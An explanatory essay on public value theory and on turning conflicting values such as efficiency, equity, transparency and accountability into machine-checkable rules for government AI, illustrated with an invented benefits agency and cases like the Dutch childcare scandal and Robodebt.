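# Turning conflicting public values into machine-checkable rules for government AI

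## Public values and what it means to check them

A public value is something that a society expects its government to provide or respect, such as efficiency, equity, transparency or accountability. Governments have always had to serve several of these at once. Agencies now use computer systems for part of that work, from hand-written eligibility rules to models that learn from old cases, and they need to find out whether the systems serve the same values. One way is a conformance check, a repeatable procedure that compares a system's design, records or decisions with stated requirements and returns a verdict. To build one, an agency has to define a word like "fairness" precisely enough for a person or a program to check it against the facts.

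Rutgers (2015), in *As Good as It Gets?*, a study of how scholars use the term "public value", cites the psychologist Daphna Oyserman's remark that values are general principles and not "specific checklists of what to do and when to do it". De Graaf (2025), in *Value-Based Governance*, separates values, the qualities that people find good or important, from norms, which prescribe conduct. A check can test only a norm, so somebody has to supply one, and the main theories of public value differ over where norms should come from.

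### Four accounts of public value

Mark Moore of the Harvard Kennedy School developed the most influential account of public value in the 1990s, as advice to public managers. *On Creating Public Value* (Moore and Khagram, 2004) presents its central idea, the "strategic triangle", as three questions. What public value does the organisation seek to produce? What sources of legitimacy and support will authorise and pay for the work? What operational capabilities will deliver the result? The answers have to fit together, so even a worthy or popular goal fails the test if no legislature will fund it or the staff cannot carry it out.

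Public managers need such a device because they have no prices to go by. Moore and Khagram imagine a car manufacturer that knows all its costs but not the cars' price or sales revenue. It would have to ask drivers how much they liked the cars, or engineers whether the cars were any good. Public managers are always in roughly this position, so they construct other measures of value, but the people who authorise their budgets disagree about what to measure. In a welfare programme, some overseers want a low total cost, some want low administrative costs, and some want no payment to reach anyone without a right to it. Others care about claimants' privacy and dignity, or about whether the money gives children a secure home. Moore and Khagram argue that although the legislature is supposed to resolve these conflicts in the agency's mandate, in practice it leaves the agency to handle them as best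 it can.

Public value covers more than service delivery. *Creating Public Value* (Moore, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a teaching note for city leaders, divides it into welfare and justice, each for the individual and for the collective. A benefit that arrives on time adds to a claimant's welfare. Protection from an arbitrary accusation of fraud is a matter of justice, which a customer satisfaction survey would not measure.

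Barry Bozeman, a scholar of public policy, developed his theory of public value failure (he also calls it "public failure") because he worried that analysts asked only whether markets were working. *Public values and public failure in US science policy* (Bozeman and Sarewitz, 2005) defines such a failure as a case in which neither the market nor the public sector provides what core public values require. Its example is AIDS drugs. Public money paid for early research, and private firms turned it into effective and profitable medicines. The policy had succeeded by the standards of market analysis, but most people with HIV worldwide still could not get the drugs.

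Bozeman and Sarewitz list six signs of failure:

- citizens lack working channels for expressing their values to decision-makers
- private parties take over something that government alone should do
- too few providers exist for a service that everyone agrees is needed
- decision-makers use a short time horizon where a longer view would change the answer
- a policy treats something irreplaceable as if money could replace it
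- a small group captures a benefit meant for the whole population

None of these is expressed as a number. The theory is explicitly intended as a framework for deliberation rather than a decision-making tool like cost–benefit analysis.

Jørgensen and Bozeman (2007), in *Public Values*, compiled an inventory of values from English-language and Scandinavian writing on politics, administration and organisations. They sorted the values into seven "constellations", each built around "nodal" values, such as human dignity and integrity, that are linked to many others. The inventory helps an agency notice values it has overlooked, but it is weaker as a basis for rules. Rutgers objects that the constellations overlap and lack clear criteria, and suggests that a value like integrity is linked to so many others because people disagree about what it means.

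The political scientist Christopher Hood sorted administrative values into three families while examining New Public Management, the movement that brought business methods into government from the 1980s. "Sigma" values concern keeping government lean and purposeful, and failure means waste. "Theta" values concern honesty and fairness, and failure means bias or abuse of office. "Lambda" values concern resilience, and failure means breakdown or catastrophe. Hood hypothesised that a single way of organising an agency can often satisfy two of the families but can hardly satisfy all three equally well.

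An agency that wants to cut waste does best with few, fixed goals and close measurement of output. Fair dealing depends more on control of the process, including who decides, on what grounds, and with what right of appeal. Resilience requires spare capacity, which looks like waste to anyone measuring economy. An agency that checks whatever is easiest to count will therefore tend to check economy, whether or not anyone decided that economy should come first.

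### Does government create value or inherit it?

Moore describes value as something managers create, while Bozeman describes values as something a society already holds, which a government can honour or fail to honour. De Graaf notes that usage partly follows this distinction. The singular "public value" tends to mean the outcomes government should bring about, and the plural "public values" tends to mean the principles and qualities that should govern how it does so.

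*Public value as care within and for practices* (Skålén, 2026) reviews the field and finds that Moore and Bozeman both ground value in the polity, meaning what citizens settle collectively through democratic processes. They still seem to disagree about how much a manager may add where those processes have given no clear answer. In *Creating Public Value*, Moore (2021) wants managers with "restless, value-seeking imaginations" who look for good uses of public money and state authority, though always subject to democratic legitimation. Critics have long replied that this puts too much weight on the manager. Bozeman's definition leaves less room for invention because it ties public values to a normative consensus about citizens' rights and obligations and the principles on which policy should rest.

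Defining public values by consensus is also a problem because consensus is often missing, as Bozeman had conceded in earlier work. Rutgers would drop it from the definition and call a value public when people argue for it as part of the general interest, whether or not everyone agrees. This issue rests on an older question about where public values come from. If they are built up from what individuals value, an agency could in principle discover them by asking people and adding up the answers, but if they belong to a culture, finding them takes politics and argument. Rutgers favours the cultural view, but the field has not settled on any view. Rutgers reports one count of 397 publications on public values, of which only 87 defined the term.

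Someone designing a check has to start before theorists settle their disagreement, and the practical difference between the two approaches is where to look for requirements. Moore's approach draws them from the agency's mandate and results, such as whether households received a secure income and at what cost. Bozeman's draws them from constitutions, statutes and settled expectations, and under it a breach is a failure even if the results are excellent. An agency needs requirements from both sources, because good average results don't excuse ignoring a claimant's rights, and careful procedure alone doesn't ensure that people have enough to live on.

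### Four values and a clash

Efficiency means achieving a given purpose with as little money, time and effort as possible. The claimant's time counts as well as the official's, so an agency does not become more efficient by moving its paperwork onto the public.

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) briefly interprets the other three values for AI. It discusses equity as non-discrimination, which means treating people fairly regardless of protected characteristics such as sex or ethnic origin. Equity concerns effects as well as intentions, and a system that learns from old records must not reproduce the inequalities in them.

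Transparency means that citizens and their representatives can inspect the basis for an agency's decisions. It is broader than explainability, which is the duty to give affected people reasons they can contest.

Accountability means that an identifiable actor must answer for each public action. AI complicates this because when a system errs, its supplier, the agency that deployed it and the official who acted on its result can each blame the others.

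Two public values conflict when no available option serves both as well as an agency could serve each alone. De Graaf observes that every benefits scheme faces one such conflict, because the agency should pay entitled people quickly and cheaply but also stop fraud. In the Netherlands, a gang had exploited a system that paid first and checked later. Parliament responded with a strict law, in force from January 2014, that required claimants to repay the entire benefit if they made any mistake and had no hardship clause. A new computer system ran the checks, and fraud control and economy took priority over equity. From 2013 onwards, the system wrongly labelled more than 26,000 parents as fraudsters, and people with an immigrant background were over-represented among them.

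In the Dutch case, a manager at the tax authority was uneasy about what the policy was doing to particular families and asked for legal advice in 2014. The lawyers answered that everything complied with the law. They did not address whether the law was defensible, which should trouble anyone who designs checks. A paper proposing to soften the law circulated in a ministry but never reached the minister.

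### An invented benefits agency

A small example, with an invented agency and invented figures, shows the parts of a check. The agency receives 10,000 benefit claims a year from two groups of people, A and B.

| Group | Claims a year | Share with errors | Claims with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 5% | 400 |
| B | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Both | 10,000 | 6% | 600 |

An error may be accidental or deliberate. The base rate of errors, or how common they are within a group, is twice as high in B, but A produces two thirds of all errors because it is much larger. A model selects claims for manual review before payment, which takes staff time and delays the money. If the agency reviewed every claim and its officials missed nothing, it would catch all 600 errors but needlessly delay payment to 9,400 people with correct claims. If it reviewed none, it would pay all 600 incorrect claims. The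 model is meant to improve on both options, and each of the four values affects what counts as an improvement.

### The five parts of a check

A conformance check can be broken into a requirement, an indicator, a threshold, evidence and a verdict. The requirement states what the agency must do or avoid, and is specific enough for the agency to fail it. For example, the agency may be required to decide claims promptly.

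The indicator is an observable quantity or fact that stands for the value, here the number of days from claim to decision. It may represent the value poorly. Moore and colleagues warn against confusing outputs, the things an organisation does, with outcomes, the changes in people's lives that make those things worth doing. A quick decision is an output, and the agency's database probably has no field for the outcome, such as whether the household could pay its rent. Leaving an indicator out is also a choice about values. De Graaf gives the example of the dashboard that the Dutch government introduced in May 2020 to guide its Covid lockdowns. It showed infections, hospital admissions and intensive-care beds, but not unemployment, mental health or lost learning, which a lockdown also affected.

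The threshold is the level the indicator must reach for the agency to pass. For example, the agency might have to decide 90% of claims within 21 days. The idea of promptness doesn't determine either number, so the record should name the person who chose them and give that person's reasons next to the figures.

Evidence is the material used to work out the indicator, which in this example means the date stamps in the case system. It can mislead even when every entry is accurate. If the clock starts only when an official marks a claim as "complete", the month a claimant spent looking for a missing document does not count as a delay. Evidence may also be absent. The agency discovers errors only by reviewing claims, so it has no direct evidence about errors in claims it paid without review.

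The verdict is usually pass or fail, but a careful check also needs a way to return "cannot tell" when there is too little evidence. Suppose the agency decided 9,120 claims in time. That is 91.2%, so the agency passes. The other 880 claimants waited longer than 21 days. If they all belonged to group B, then 44% of that group waited too long and nobody in group A did. The agency would still pass, because this check measures only speed across all claims, and a separate check is needed for equity.

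### Design, decision and pattern

A check can examine a system's design, a single decision, or the pattern across many decisions. Passing one of these checks does not guarantee passing the others.

Rystrøm and colleagues describe a hand-coded system that refuses a benefit to anyone who has been continuously unemployed for more than six months. An auditor who inspects the design finds a short, legible rule that doesn't mention sex. An official who re-examines one refusal finds that the applicant had been out of work for seven months and that the system applied the rule correctly. Neither check reveals that the rule may shut out women who have taken maternity leave, but comparing refusals among women with refusals among men would. A more searching design check might have caught the problem earlier by asking who was likely to have a six-month gap, but only if the auditor had thought of maternity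 leave.

Conversely, comparing groups can fail to reveal a mistake in a single case. Suppose the invented agency treats its two groups evenly by every measure it has, but one official misreads a payslip and refuses a claim that the agency should have paid. One mistake among 10,000 decisions will not show up in those measures, but the claimant can expose it if the agency gives reasons and hears appeals.

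The agency can also check the three at different times. It can check the model's design before the model processes any claims, by looking at which facts about a claimant the model uses, whether it keeps a log, and which official can overrule it. It can check a decision on the day an official makes it, by confirming that the claimant received reasons and that a named person is responsible for the result. A pattern takes months of claims to appear, and by then the agency has already delayed or refused some of them. To check a pattern, the agency must also decide what to compare, because when two groups have base rates of 5% and 10%, two reasonable measures of equal treatment can give opposite results on the same records.

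## Listing an agency's values and sorting the conflicts

Before writing requirements, an agency needs a list of the values that bind it. A useful entry includes the value, the text or body that gives it authority, and the other values it conflicts with. The source of authority determines who may change the entry. A head of department can rewrite an office guideline but not a statute. If the two conflict, the statute overrides any requirement based on the guideline.

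### Where the list comes from

In late 2022 the Swedish Agency for Public Management asked the 34 members of a European network of public administrations where their basic principles come from. *Good administration in European countries* (2023) reports the 24 replies. Twelve members derive the principles from the constitution and nine from other laws. The other three have them only in codes of conduct or similar documents.

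A constitution is hard to amend, so a check based on one should not need rebuilding after every election. But constitutions are very general. Legislators often develop their principles in statutes, and governments then make them more concrete in decrees and codes. Someone writing a check will find most of the usable wording in the lower-level texts, but needs the higher-level ones to show that the wording is binding. This is fairly easy in Estonia, where the code of ethics is mandatory for civil servants and has an explanatory section that cites the main laws behind the values.

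Administrative codes can also fit the work of a particular body. The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Ethical guidelines for the public service* cover the whole Norwegian civil service, but each organisation must assess whether it needs supplementary guidelines. The same word may then come to mean different things in different offices. *Different strokes for different folks* (2024) examined 219 values in the official statements of 61 Nordic central government agencies and found that their meanings varied. Respondents to the Swedish survey also complained that agencies work in silos, each following values tied to its own mission that can compete with the general ones.

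A president can issue an executive order without waiting for the legislature, but a successor can cancel it just as fast. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, give a current US example. Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to apply two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, when they select AI models. Wa Nkongolo (2026), in *Pluralism in AI Governance*, contrasts a 2023 order that laid the groundwork for safety testing and civil rights protections with the turn towards deregulation in 2025.

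Doctors, auditors and academics bring norms from their professions. Linnaeus University's *Common values and ethical foundations for state employees* describes the Swedish university as both a knowledge organisation based on academic values and a public authority. Professional norms reflect knowledge of the work that few legislators have, but a profession can also use them to protect its own members.

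The last source is consultation. Umeå University, another Swedish state university, invited every department to submit dilemmas in which interests, principles and values conflict, and built its discussion material from the answers. Consultation is probably the best way to find such conflicts, because staff meet several values in the same case, whereas a constitution sets them out one by one. However, it can't create a legal duty, and an agency that asks only its own staff will hear little from claimants. An agency could sensibly use the law to determine which values must be on the list, and the other sources to interpret those values and find where they conflict.

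### Sweden's six principles

Sweden has an official list for all state employees. It rests partly on *The Instrument of Government* (1974), one of the country's four fundamental laws, which opens with the statement that all public power proceeds from the people. Arbetsgivarverket's *Values for government employees* (2019), from the state employers' agency, sets out the six principles, and de Fine Licht (2025), in *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance*, explains what each requires:

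- democracy: authorities work on behalf of the citizens
- legality: decisions need support in law, and officials must justify them by reference to specific rules
- objectivity: officials act factually, impartially and consistently
- free formation of opinion: anyone may scrutinise the authorities, and employees may speak out without reprisals
- respect for equal worth, freedom and dignity: this includes non-discrimination and the protection of personal data
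- efficiency and service: authorities keep costs and waiting times down, stay accessible and write plainly

The list doesn't rank the six principles, and putting legality first would not resolve conflicts between them. The constitution requires officials to exercise public power under the law, but all six principles have a basis in law, so an official can't use that requirement to choose between two that conflict.

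The Swedish principles also do not correspond one-to-one with the four values in the benefits example. Equity falls partly under objectivity and partly under respect. Transparency falls under legality, which requires agencies to give reasons, and under free formation of opinion, which gives the public a right of access. Efficiency and service share an entry, although they can conflict, as when an agency saves money by closing its telephone line. Jensen, Schott and Steen (2021), in *Value Conflicts in Public Organizations*, point out that tensions arise within clusters of values as well as between them.

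A government can add to the list for one agency. The Swedish government, for instance, directed the Public Employment Service to focus on the people furthest from the labour market. That agency's list therefore has seven entries, and the seventh gives at least some indication of a priority.

### Whose values count?

Officials do not all hold the same values. In *Coping With Public Value Conflicts*, Gjalt de Graaf, Leo Huberts and Remco Smulders studied which values administrators in a municipality and a hospital hold, which conflicts they experience and how they cope with them. They found six clusters of values and identified the conflicts typical of different public organisations. Two case studies can't show how common each cluster is across government, but they suggest that a list written by one management team may reflect only some of the views inside the agency, and that borrowing another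 agency's list of conflicts is risky.

The public may have other priorities still. In *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, Schiff, Schiff and Pierson (2021) tested this with an experiment on 1,460 American adults, whom they recruited in June 2019 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read one of eight short texts about a local government body that relies on a predictive algorithm. Four texts concerned a child welfare department that estimates the risk of abuse or neglect, and four a court that estimates whether a detainee will fail to appear for trial. In each setting, one text described bias, one a lack of transparency and one a lack of human responsiveness, and a control text mentioned no failure.

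Participants then rated their feelings about the system, their trust in its decisions and its effect on the quality of services, each on a scale from −10 to 10. The table gives the average change compared with the control text, with both settings combined.

| Failure described | Feelings | Trust | Service quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | −1.50 | −1.33 | −1.58 |
| Lack of transparency | −1.09 | −0.84 | −1.05 |
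| Lack of human responsiveness | −0.78 | −0.41 | −0.73 |

Bias lowered the ratings for feelings and quality by about a third of a standard deviation, and lack of transparency by about a fifth. For responsiveness, only the effect on feelings was statistically significant at the 5% level. Conservatives viewed the algorithms more favourably to begin with, but the experiment detected no difference in how conservatives and liberals reacted to the failures. Schiff and colleagues had also expected people to mind failures more when children were involved than when detainees were, but found no significant difference.

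These results are good evidence that people care about bias and opacity in government systems, even when they don't expect to be affected much. The ranking is less certain. On feelings, the gap between bias and transparency is 0.42 points, roughly the standard error of either effect, and a more alarming text about transparency might have closed it. Mechanical Turk participants also tend to be younger, more liberal and more often male than the population.

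None of the survey's texts described a slow or expensive service, which is the more serious limit for an agency. Schiff and colleagues took the adoption of AI as given and measured reactions to three failures, so their figures can't show how much delay people would accept for less bias. The survey helps an agency justify the values on its list but does little to settle their conflicts with efficiency.

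### Four kinds of conflict

Six principles make fifteen pairs, and any pair might conflict. De Fine Licht begins by defining the terms precisely and looking for the deeper values behind them, because some conflicts disappear at that stage. With small changes, this procedure sorts conflicts into four kinds. A conflict is apparent if it disappears once everyone uses the same definitions. A remaining conflict is technical if a better design would serve both sides as well as each could be served alone. Any other conflict is internal if the two sides are readings of one value, and fundamental if they are different values.

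Apparent conflicts are common because the terms for administrative values are loosely defined. In the European survey, the French definition of "professionalism" included both a duty of secrecy and a duty to inform the public, while the Belgian one stressed quality, innovation and attention to customers. A conflict between professionalism and transparency could therefore be real under the French definition and only apparent under the Belgian one.

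The Swedish Public Employment Service faced a technical conflict when it introduced a neural network to sort jobseekers by how close they are to finding work. A neural network's learned logic is hard even for experts to inspect. The network was 68% accurate, against 66% for a more interpretable linear model, and two percentage points matter with hundreds of thousands of decisions a year. Choosing between these two models meant choosing between accuracy and explanation. But the service had also tested a combination of a decision tree and six linear models, which was 74% accurate and still interpretable.

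De Fine Licht suggests there could still be compelling reasons to use the neural network. Such networks have outperformed simpler models elsewhere, and the government had directed agencies to adopt AI, a label that may not cover simple models. Neither reason helps a jobseeker whose prediction is both less accurate and harder to explain.

The same system raises an internal conflict over fairness. Immigrants and people with disabilities find work less often than other jobseekers, and when groups find work at different rates, a model generally cannot meet every common definition of fairness at once. Better engineering may reduce the model's errors, but someone still has to choose which definition it should meet.

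Legality and efficiency conflict in a more basic way. A caseworker who has to justify a decision needs time to understand it, but the fastest procedure is to accept whatever the system recommends. De Fine Licht treats conflicts between values this fundamental as cases of incommensurability, in which it is not determinately true that one option is better or that the two are equally good. That seems too broad, because an official can face a real conflict between efficiency and accountability and still see that preventing a false accusation is worth ten minutes of staff time. Only some fundamental conflicts leave the options incommensurable, and an agency needs a priority rule for those.

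The table applies the test to the invented benefits agency.

| Values | What seems to collide | Kind | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and privacy | One team wants to publish "the basis of decisions", and another thinks this means claimants' files | Apparent | Define it as the rules and the types of fact the model uses |
| Efficiency and transparency | A neural network finds errors well, but nobody can explain why it picked a claim | Technical, if a readable model does as well | Test both models on the same claims |
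| Equity and equity | The agency can equalise the false positive rate between groups, or the share of claims it reviews | Internal | Choose a reading and record who chose it |
| Efficiency and accountability | An official who must answer for a refusal needs time to study the claim | Fundamental | Set a priority rule |

The equity row can be read in two ways, as these invented figures show. Suppose the model catches 80% of the errors in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the correct claims in each. It then selects 1,080 claims from group A, or 13.5%, and 340 from group B, or 17%. People with correct claims run the same risk of review in both groups, which is one reading of equity, but another reading would count the result as unequal because a larger share of group B's claims is reviewed. To lower group B's selection rate to 13.5% without changing its false positive rate, the agency would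 have to catch only 45% of the errors there.

The conflict in the last row is partly technical. If an official spends an hour on each of the 1,420 selected claims, the reviews take 1,420 hours a year. Better software might halve that, but officials still couldn't spend the remaining 710 hours on other claims.

An agency that mistakes a technical conflict for a fundamental one gives up something it could have kept. If it makes the opposite mistake, it can put off the choice for years while waiting for a better version of the system, and the trade-off in the existing version stays in force by default.

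### When the type of system changes

A list of conflicts can go out of date even if the law stays the same. Rystrøm and colleagues divide government AI systems into five types by what each lets officials and citizens do. When an agency moves from one type to another, the values at stake change.

In a hand-coded system, people write the decision rules. Florida, Texas and California have used such systems to determine eligibility for benefits, and the systems typically failed because rules were coded wrongly or the software distorted policy. The main tension is between treating everyone uniformly and considering individual circumstances. It can also become unclear who is responsible for decisions once officials' discretion has moved into software.

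A glass-box system learns its rules from data, but experts can inspect them. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Transparency can conflict with equity in these systems, because a model simple enough to read may fit the majority well and everyone else poorly. In the benefits agency, where group A makes 80% of the claims, a simple model could look accurate overall and still serve group B badly.

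Neural networks like the Swedish one are black-box systems. They often perform better on complicated data, but their results are harder for claimants to contest and for officials to justify. Rystrøm and colleagues call the trade-off between flexibility and interpretability technically inevitable. The Swedish employment figures show that this trade-off does not decide every case, so an agency should test for it before giving up explanations.

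General-purpose systems, such as large language models, are black boxes, and an outside company has usually trained them. Using them adds a developer and a cloud provider to the parties who can blame one another for an error. They can also produce a fluent explanation that doesn't reflect how they reached their answer. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on such models, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

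Agentic systems carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Estonia is upgrading its Bürokratt chatbot in this direction, so that it can query public databases for a citizen. Such agents could improve access by making benefits much easier to claim, but a surge of automated requests could overwhelm the office that handles them. Officials would also need to supervise the agents while they work, because a review of finished decisions may come too late.

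Rystrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the type doesn't determine everything, because the same algorithm can produce different results in different organisations. A change of type is still a good reason to go through the list again.

### Who chooses the values of a bought model?

An agency that codes its own eligibility rules can decide which values go into them, but if it buys a general-purpose model, engineers at a few companies have already shaped how the model tends to respond. Frazier and Reddie argue that the public should have a say in which of these models governments use. They cite tests by *The Washington Post* in which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 were the only leading models to give ideologically neutral answers to policy questions at least half the time. ChatGPT-5.5 gave left-leaning answers in the vast majority of cases. The executive order calls for neutrality, but it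 is still unclear how agencies should weigh such differences or when a model is too skewed to use.

They propose measuring "public reasoning fidelity", meaning how closely a model's reasoning matches that of a representative group of citizens. A committee of experts and lay members would write hypothetical cases for one field, such as policing or the courts, and keep them secret until the test. A panel of citizens chosen by lottery would study the facts and competing arguments, then give its decisions and reasons. The models would receive the same material. The committee would compare the models' decisions and reasons with the panel's, so a model that reached the panel's answer on grounds the panel rejected would score lower. Congress would set up a commission to run the process, with staggered terms and a cap on each party's seats to limit political capture.

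Frazier and Reddie raise several objections themselves. The score rewards a model for resembling the public, even where the public is mistaken, and developers would start to optimise for the score. The public has no single view on abortion or immigration, and an average could describe a position that almost nobody holds. They suggest testing instead whether a model represents the competing views fairly. On technical subjects such as bank capital, lay panels would depend heavily on how the experts framed the facts.

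There is also a case for leaving the choice to elected governments. Voters can remove a government, unlike a panel chosen by lottery. Ministers and officials have to respect constitutional limits, and they may have expertise or classified information that a panel lacks. Under *The Instrument of Government*, Swedish democracy works through representative and parliamentary government and local self-government, so on that view the public already has its say. But people vote on whole programmes, and they can't hold a minister to account for a model's assumptions if nobody has measured them.

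Frazier and Reddie want the best-matching model to receive a significant preference in procurement, but they later describe the narrower purpose of showing officials and the public where a model's reasoning diverges from their own. The narrower purpose is easier to defend against the objections. A benefits agency could publish the comparison and leave the decision with the minister, who would have to explain why a divergence was acceptable. The minister would also need to be free to overrule the panel, because a majority drawn from group A might be content with a model that treats group B unfairly.

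## How administrators handle value conflicts, and which ways can become rules

The usual account is that officials handle value conflicts by balancing, accepting less of one value to get more of another. In 2004 the policy scholars David Thacher and Martin Rein argued that officials often use other strategies, and they identified three from studies of crime, retirement and refugee policy: firewalls, cycling and casuistry. In 2006 Jenny Stewart, who studies policy change, added hybridisation, incrementalism and bias. De Graaf has since collected the evidence on how all six work.

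| Strategy | What officials do | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Give each value to a separate body | Every value has a committed defender | The bodies learn little from one another |
| Cycling | Pursue one value for a time, then another | Avoids paralysis and leaves room for new ideas | Progress on one value can weaken the other |
| Casuistry | Compare each case with similar earlier ones | The solution can fit the case | Takes time and puts pressure on staff |
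| Hybridisation | Keep policies with different values in force together | No value drops out | Staff get little guidance |
| Incrementalism | Move towards one value in small steps | Dampens opposition | Opponents can carry on as before |
| Bias | Put one value first | Staff and citizens know what to expect | The neglected values can suffer badly |

The strategies overlap, and an agency may use several at once. For example, if it makes a different department responsible for each value, each department may develop a bias towards its own value.

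To turn a strategy into a rule, the agency has to state what its officials must do, and its log, the dated record of what people and software did in each case, has to show whether they did it.

### Balancing

The textbook form of balancing is cost–benefit analysis, which puts a price on each value and picks the option with the best total. Anyone with the figures can repeat the calculation. Most balancing is less formal. De Graaf reports that a Dutch alderman, a member of a municipality's executive, described a road that would greatly improve access for businesses at the edge of a village but cut off the villagers. Aldermen often said they decided such cases by asking what served most of the municipality. This weighs the two interests, but the file may show only that the municipality approved the road, and two aldermen could approve it after weighing the interests quite differently.

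A rule can require an official to record the options, the value each would damage and the reason for the choice, but it can't guarantee that the official weighs the values well. A program can confirm that the official filled in every field. It should also search for wording repeated across files, because a standard paragraph pasted into 500 files doesn't explain the decision in any of them.

Governments sometimes compensate the people who lose from a decision. When Schiphol Airport near Amsterdam got permission to expand, local residents received noise insulation. In the province of Groningen, where gas extraction caused earthquakes, each euro of compensation for damaged houses cost another 74 cents to administer. An extension of Rotterdam's harbour destroyed a nature reserve, and the plan included restoring the plants and animals in another area, but this never happened. Compensation is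 one of the easier parts of a balance between values to check, because a promise can have an amount and a date. In Rotterdam, a required inspection of the replacement site by a certain year would have given a clear fail.

### Separate bodies

Many Western governments have created environment departments to defend environmental values, while the departments responsible for production kept the same policies. Stewart used this as an example of a firewall. The production departments had little reason to learn from the environment departments. She saw a similar problem in Australian education, where separate funding arrangements for government and non-government schools hindered useful debate about both.

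Firewalls are the easiest of the six strategies to turn into a sound rule, because accountants already use one. Under separation of duties, the person who approves a payment may not also make it. The hypothetical benefits agency could let its fraud team choose which claims to review but require officials from another unit to decide them. For each reviewed claim, a program would look up who selected it and who decided it, and report a breach if they were the same person or belonged to the same unit.

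The test shows that two people handled the claim, but the second may have just agreed with the first. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials manually reviewed the parents an automatic system had selected but rarely corrected its result. The agency therefore also needs to measure how often the second person disagrees. In the invented figures used earlier, the model selects 1,420 claims, of which 940 are correct. If the reviewers clear only 50 of them, they are probably deferring to the model.

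Even separate institutions can make the same mistake. Norway's welfare agency, NAV, penalised people who had travelled within the European Economic Area while receiving benefits, although European rules Norway had accepted allowed this. At least 4,100 people lost benefits, and some went to jail. Prosecutors and courts upheld the agency's interpretation for years. De Graaf attributes the scandal to the same preoccupation with fraud as in the Netherlands. These institutions could have passed a separation-of-duties test throughout, because it checks who made each decision, not whether they applied the right law.

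### Reasoning from earlier cases

Police officers need to deal effectively with criminals without using too much force. Thacher and Rein gave this as an example of casuistry, because how much force is too much often depends on the situation. Officers can compare the situation with others they know instead of deducing the answer from a general principle. De Graaf points out that front-line staff need full information about the relevant circumstances to do this, but such information is short-lived and scattered among many people.

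A program that reasons from cases needs a store of precedents and a way to measure how similar a new case is to them. Suppose a claimant misses the deadline for submitting a document, and the benefits agency's store holds two earlier cases.

| Fact | New claim | Case 1: refused | Case 2: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of delay | Short | Short | Long |
| Claimant in hospital | Yes | No | Yes |
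| Children in the household | Yes | Yes | No |
| First missed deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If every fact counts equally, the new claim matches case 1 on three facts out of four and case 2 on only two, so the program refuses it. If being in hospital counts three times as much as any other fact, case 1 scores three out of six and case 2 scores four, so the program accepts the claim. Whoever sets these weights decides what excuses a late document. An official who compares the cases also weights the facts, often without noticing. The program applies the same weights to everyone, which is fairer if the weights are good and worse if they aren't.

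It's safer to let officials draw the analogies and use the program to find inconsistencies. The log would record the precedent the official relied on, the facts that matched and any difference the official thought decisive. The program could then send a supervisor pairs of nearly identical claims that had opposite results. It shouldn't automatically mark them as errors, because the database may have no field for the fact that justified the difference.

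Precedents also go out of date. De Graaf and Meijer's exploratory study of the Dutch police, *Social Media and Value Conflicts*, reports that officials' ways of coping with value conflicts rely partly on procedures and training, and that social media has unsettled these ways of coping. For instance, police who had decided how much to tell the public about an operation may have to decide again once bystanders can post about it live. Each case in the store therefore needs a date, and someone has to be able to retire cases that no longer apply.

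### Taking turns

Many police departments cycle between cracking down on crime and repairing relations with the community. Stewart described a similar pattern in criminal justice, where tough periods fill the jails and lenient ones provoke a conservative backlash. De Graaf also finds cycling in social security, where an efficient benefits system overlooks individual circumstances until a scandal breaks. Officials then give more attention to individual cases until the system seems too expensive.

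A program that compares decisions can flag this as inconsistency. Suppose the benefits agency reviews 1,420 claims one year and, after complaints about delays, only 700 the next. The agency may then treat two claimants with identical facts differently because they applied a year apart. A check of both years together would find this unequal treatment, which a check of either year alone could miss.

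To make cycling a rule, the agency has to date each priority and state what ends each phase, such as a fixed term or a certain number of upheld complaints. The log must record which version of the policy was in force when an official decided each claim, so that a program can test the claim against that version. The agency would still have to explain to the two claimants why the year should matter. That is easier when the year affects the number of routine reviews than when it affects the amount of a benefit. For some decisions, equal treatment probably rules out cycling.

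Cycling can also be productive. Thacher and Rein called it "spiralling" when an organisation gets better at serving both values over time. An agency can look for this by comparing one strict phase with the next. Suppose the model catches 80% of errors in both phases and wrongly flags 10% of correct claims in the first. If it wrongly flags only 7% in the second, the agency has learned something between the two phases. If it wrongly flags 13%, the agency is getting worse.

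### Mixing values, small steps and putting one value first

British local government adopted market-style management but kept its older public service ethos. Officials were supposed to be efficient and responsive while remaining professional and neutral. Stewart called this hybridisation, and it often happens because a new government inherits its predecessor's policies and adds its own. All the values remain in official policy, and staff have to reconcile them in their daily work. De Graaf adds that competing perspectives can disguise bad performance, presumably because an office that does poorly by one standard can point to another.

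In code, a hybrid policy is a set of requirements that all apply at once. A program can find some contradictions between them before staff have to apply them. If one rule requires officials to decide every claim within 21 days and another requires them to wait 28 days for a claimant's comments before refusing, no refusal can comply with both. Other hybrids contain no contradiction but require more hours of work than the staff have. In those cases, the log can show which requirement the staff failed to meet.

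Incrementalism suits situations where officials lack information or where a sudden change would provoke a fight. A check that compares each period only with the one before can miss a large cumulative change. Suppose an agency interviews half of its claimants by telephone and cuts that share by two percentage points a quarter. If a rule allows changes of up to two points a quarter, the cuts would pass ten times in a row, and the share would fall to 30% without anyone having approved a cut of that size. The rule also needs to limit the total change from a fixed starting point.

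Bias is the easiest strategy to automate because a program needs only one goal. Australia's "Robodebt" programme aimed to recover 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years from people the government thought it had overpaid. The system compared old benefit records with tax returns, and in many cases it averaged a person's earnings over the year. For example, a worker might earn $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the second half. Averaging over 26 fortnights makes it look as if the worker earned $1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits, when they actually earned nothing in that period.

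After complaints and inquiries, a federal court ruled the programme unlawful. The government had to start repaying more than a billion dollars to over 400,000 people, and de Graaf cites reports of suicides. A consistency check would have found little wrong, since the system could apply the same formula to everyone. An agency that deliberately puts one value first should therefore list the values it is neglecting and track at least one indicator for each. It could also set minimum levels for those values.

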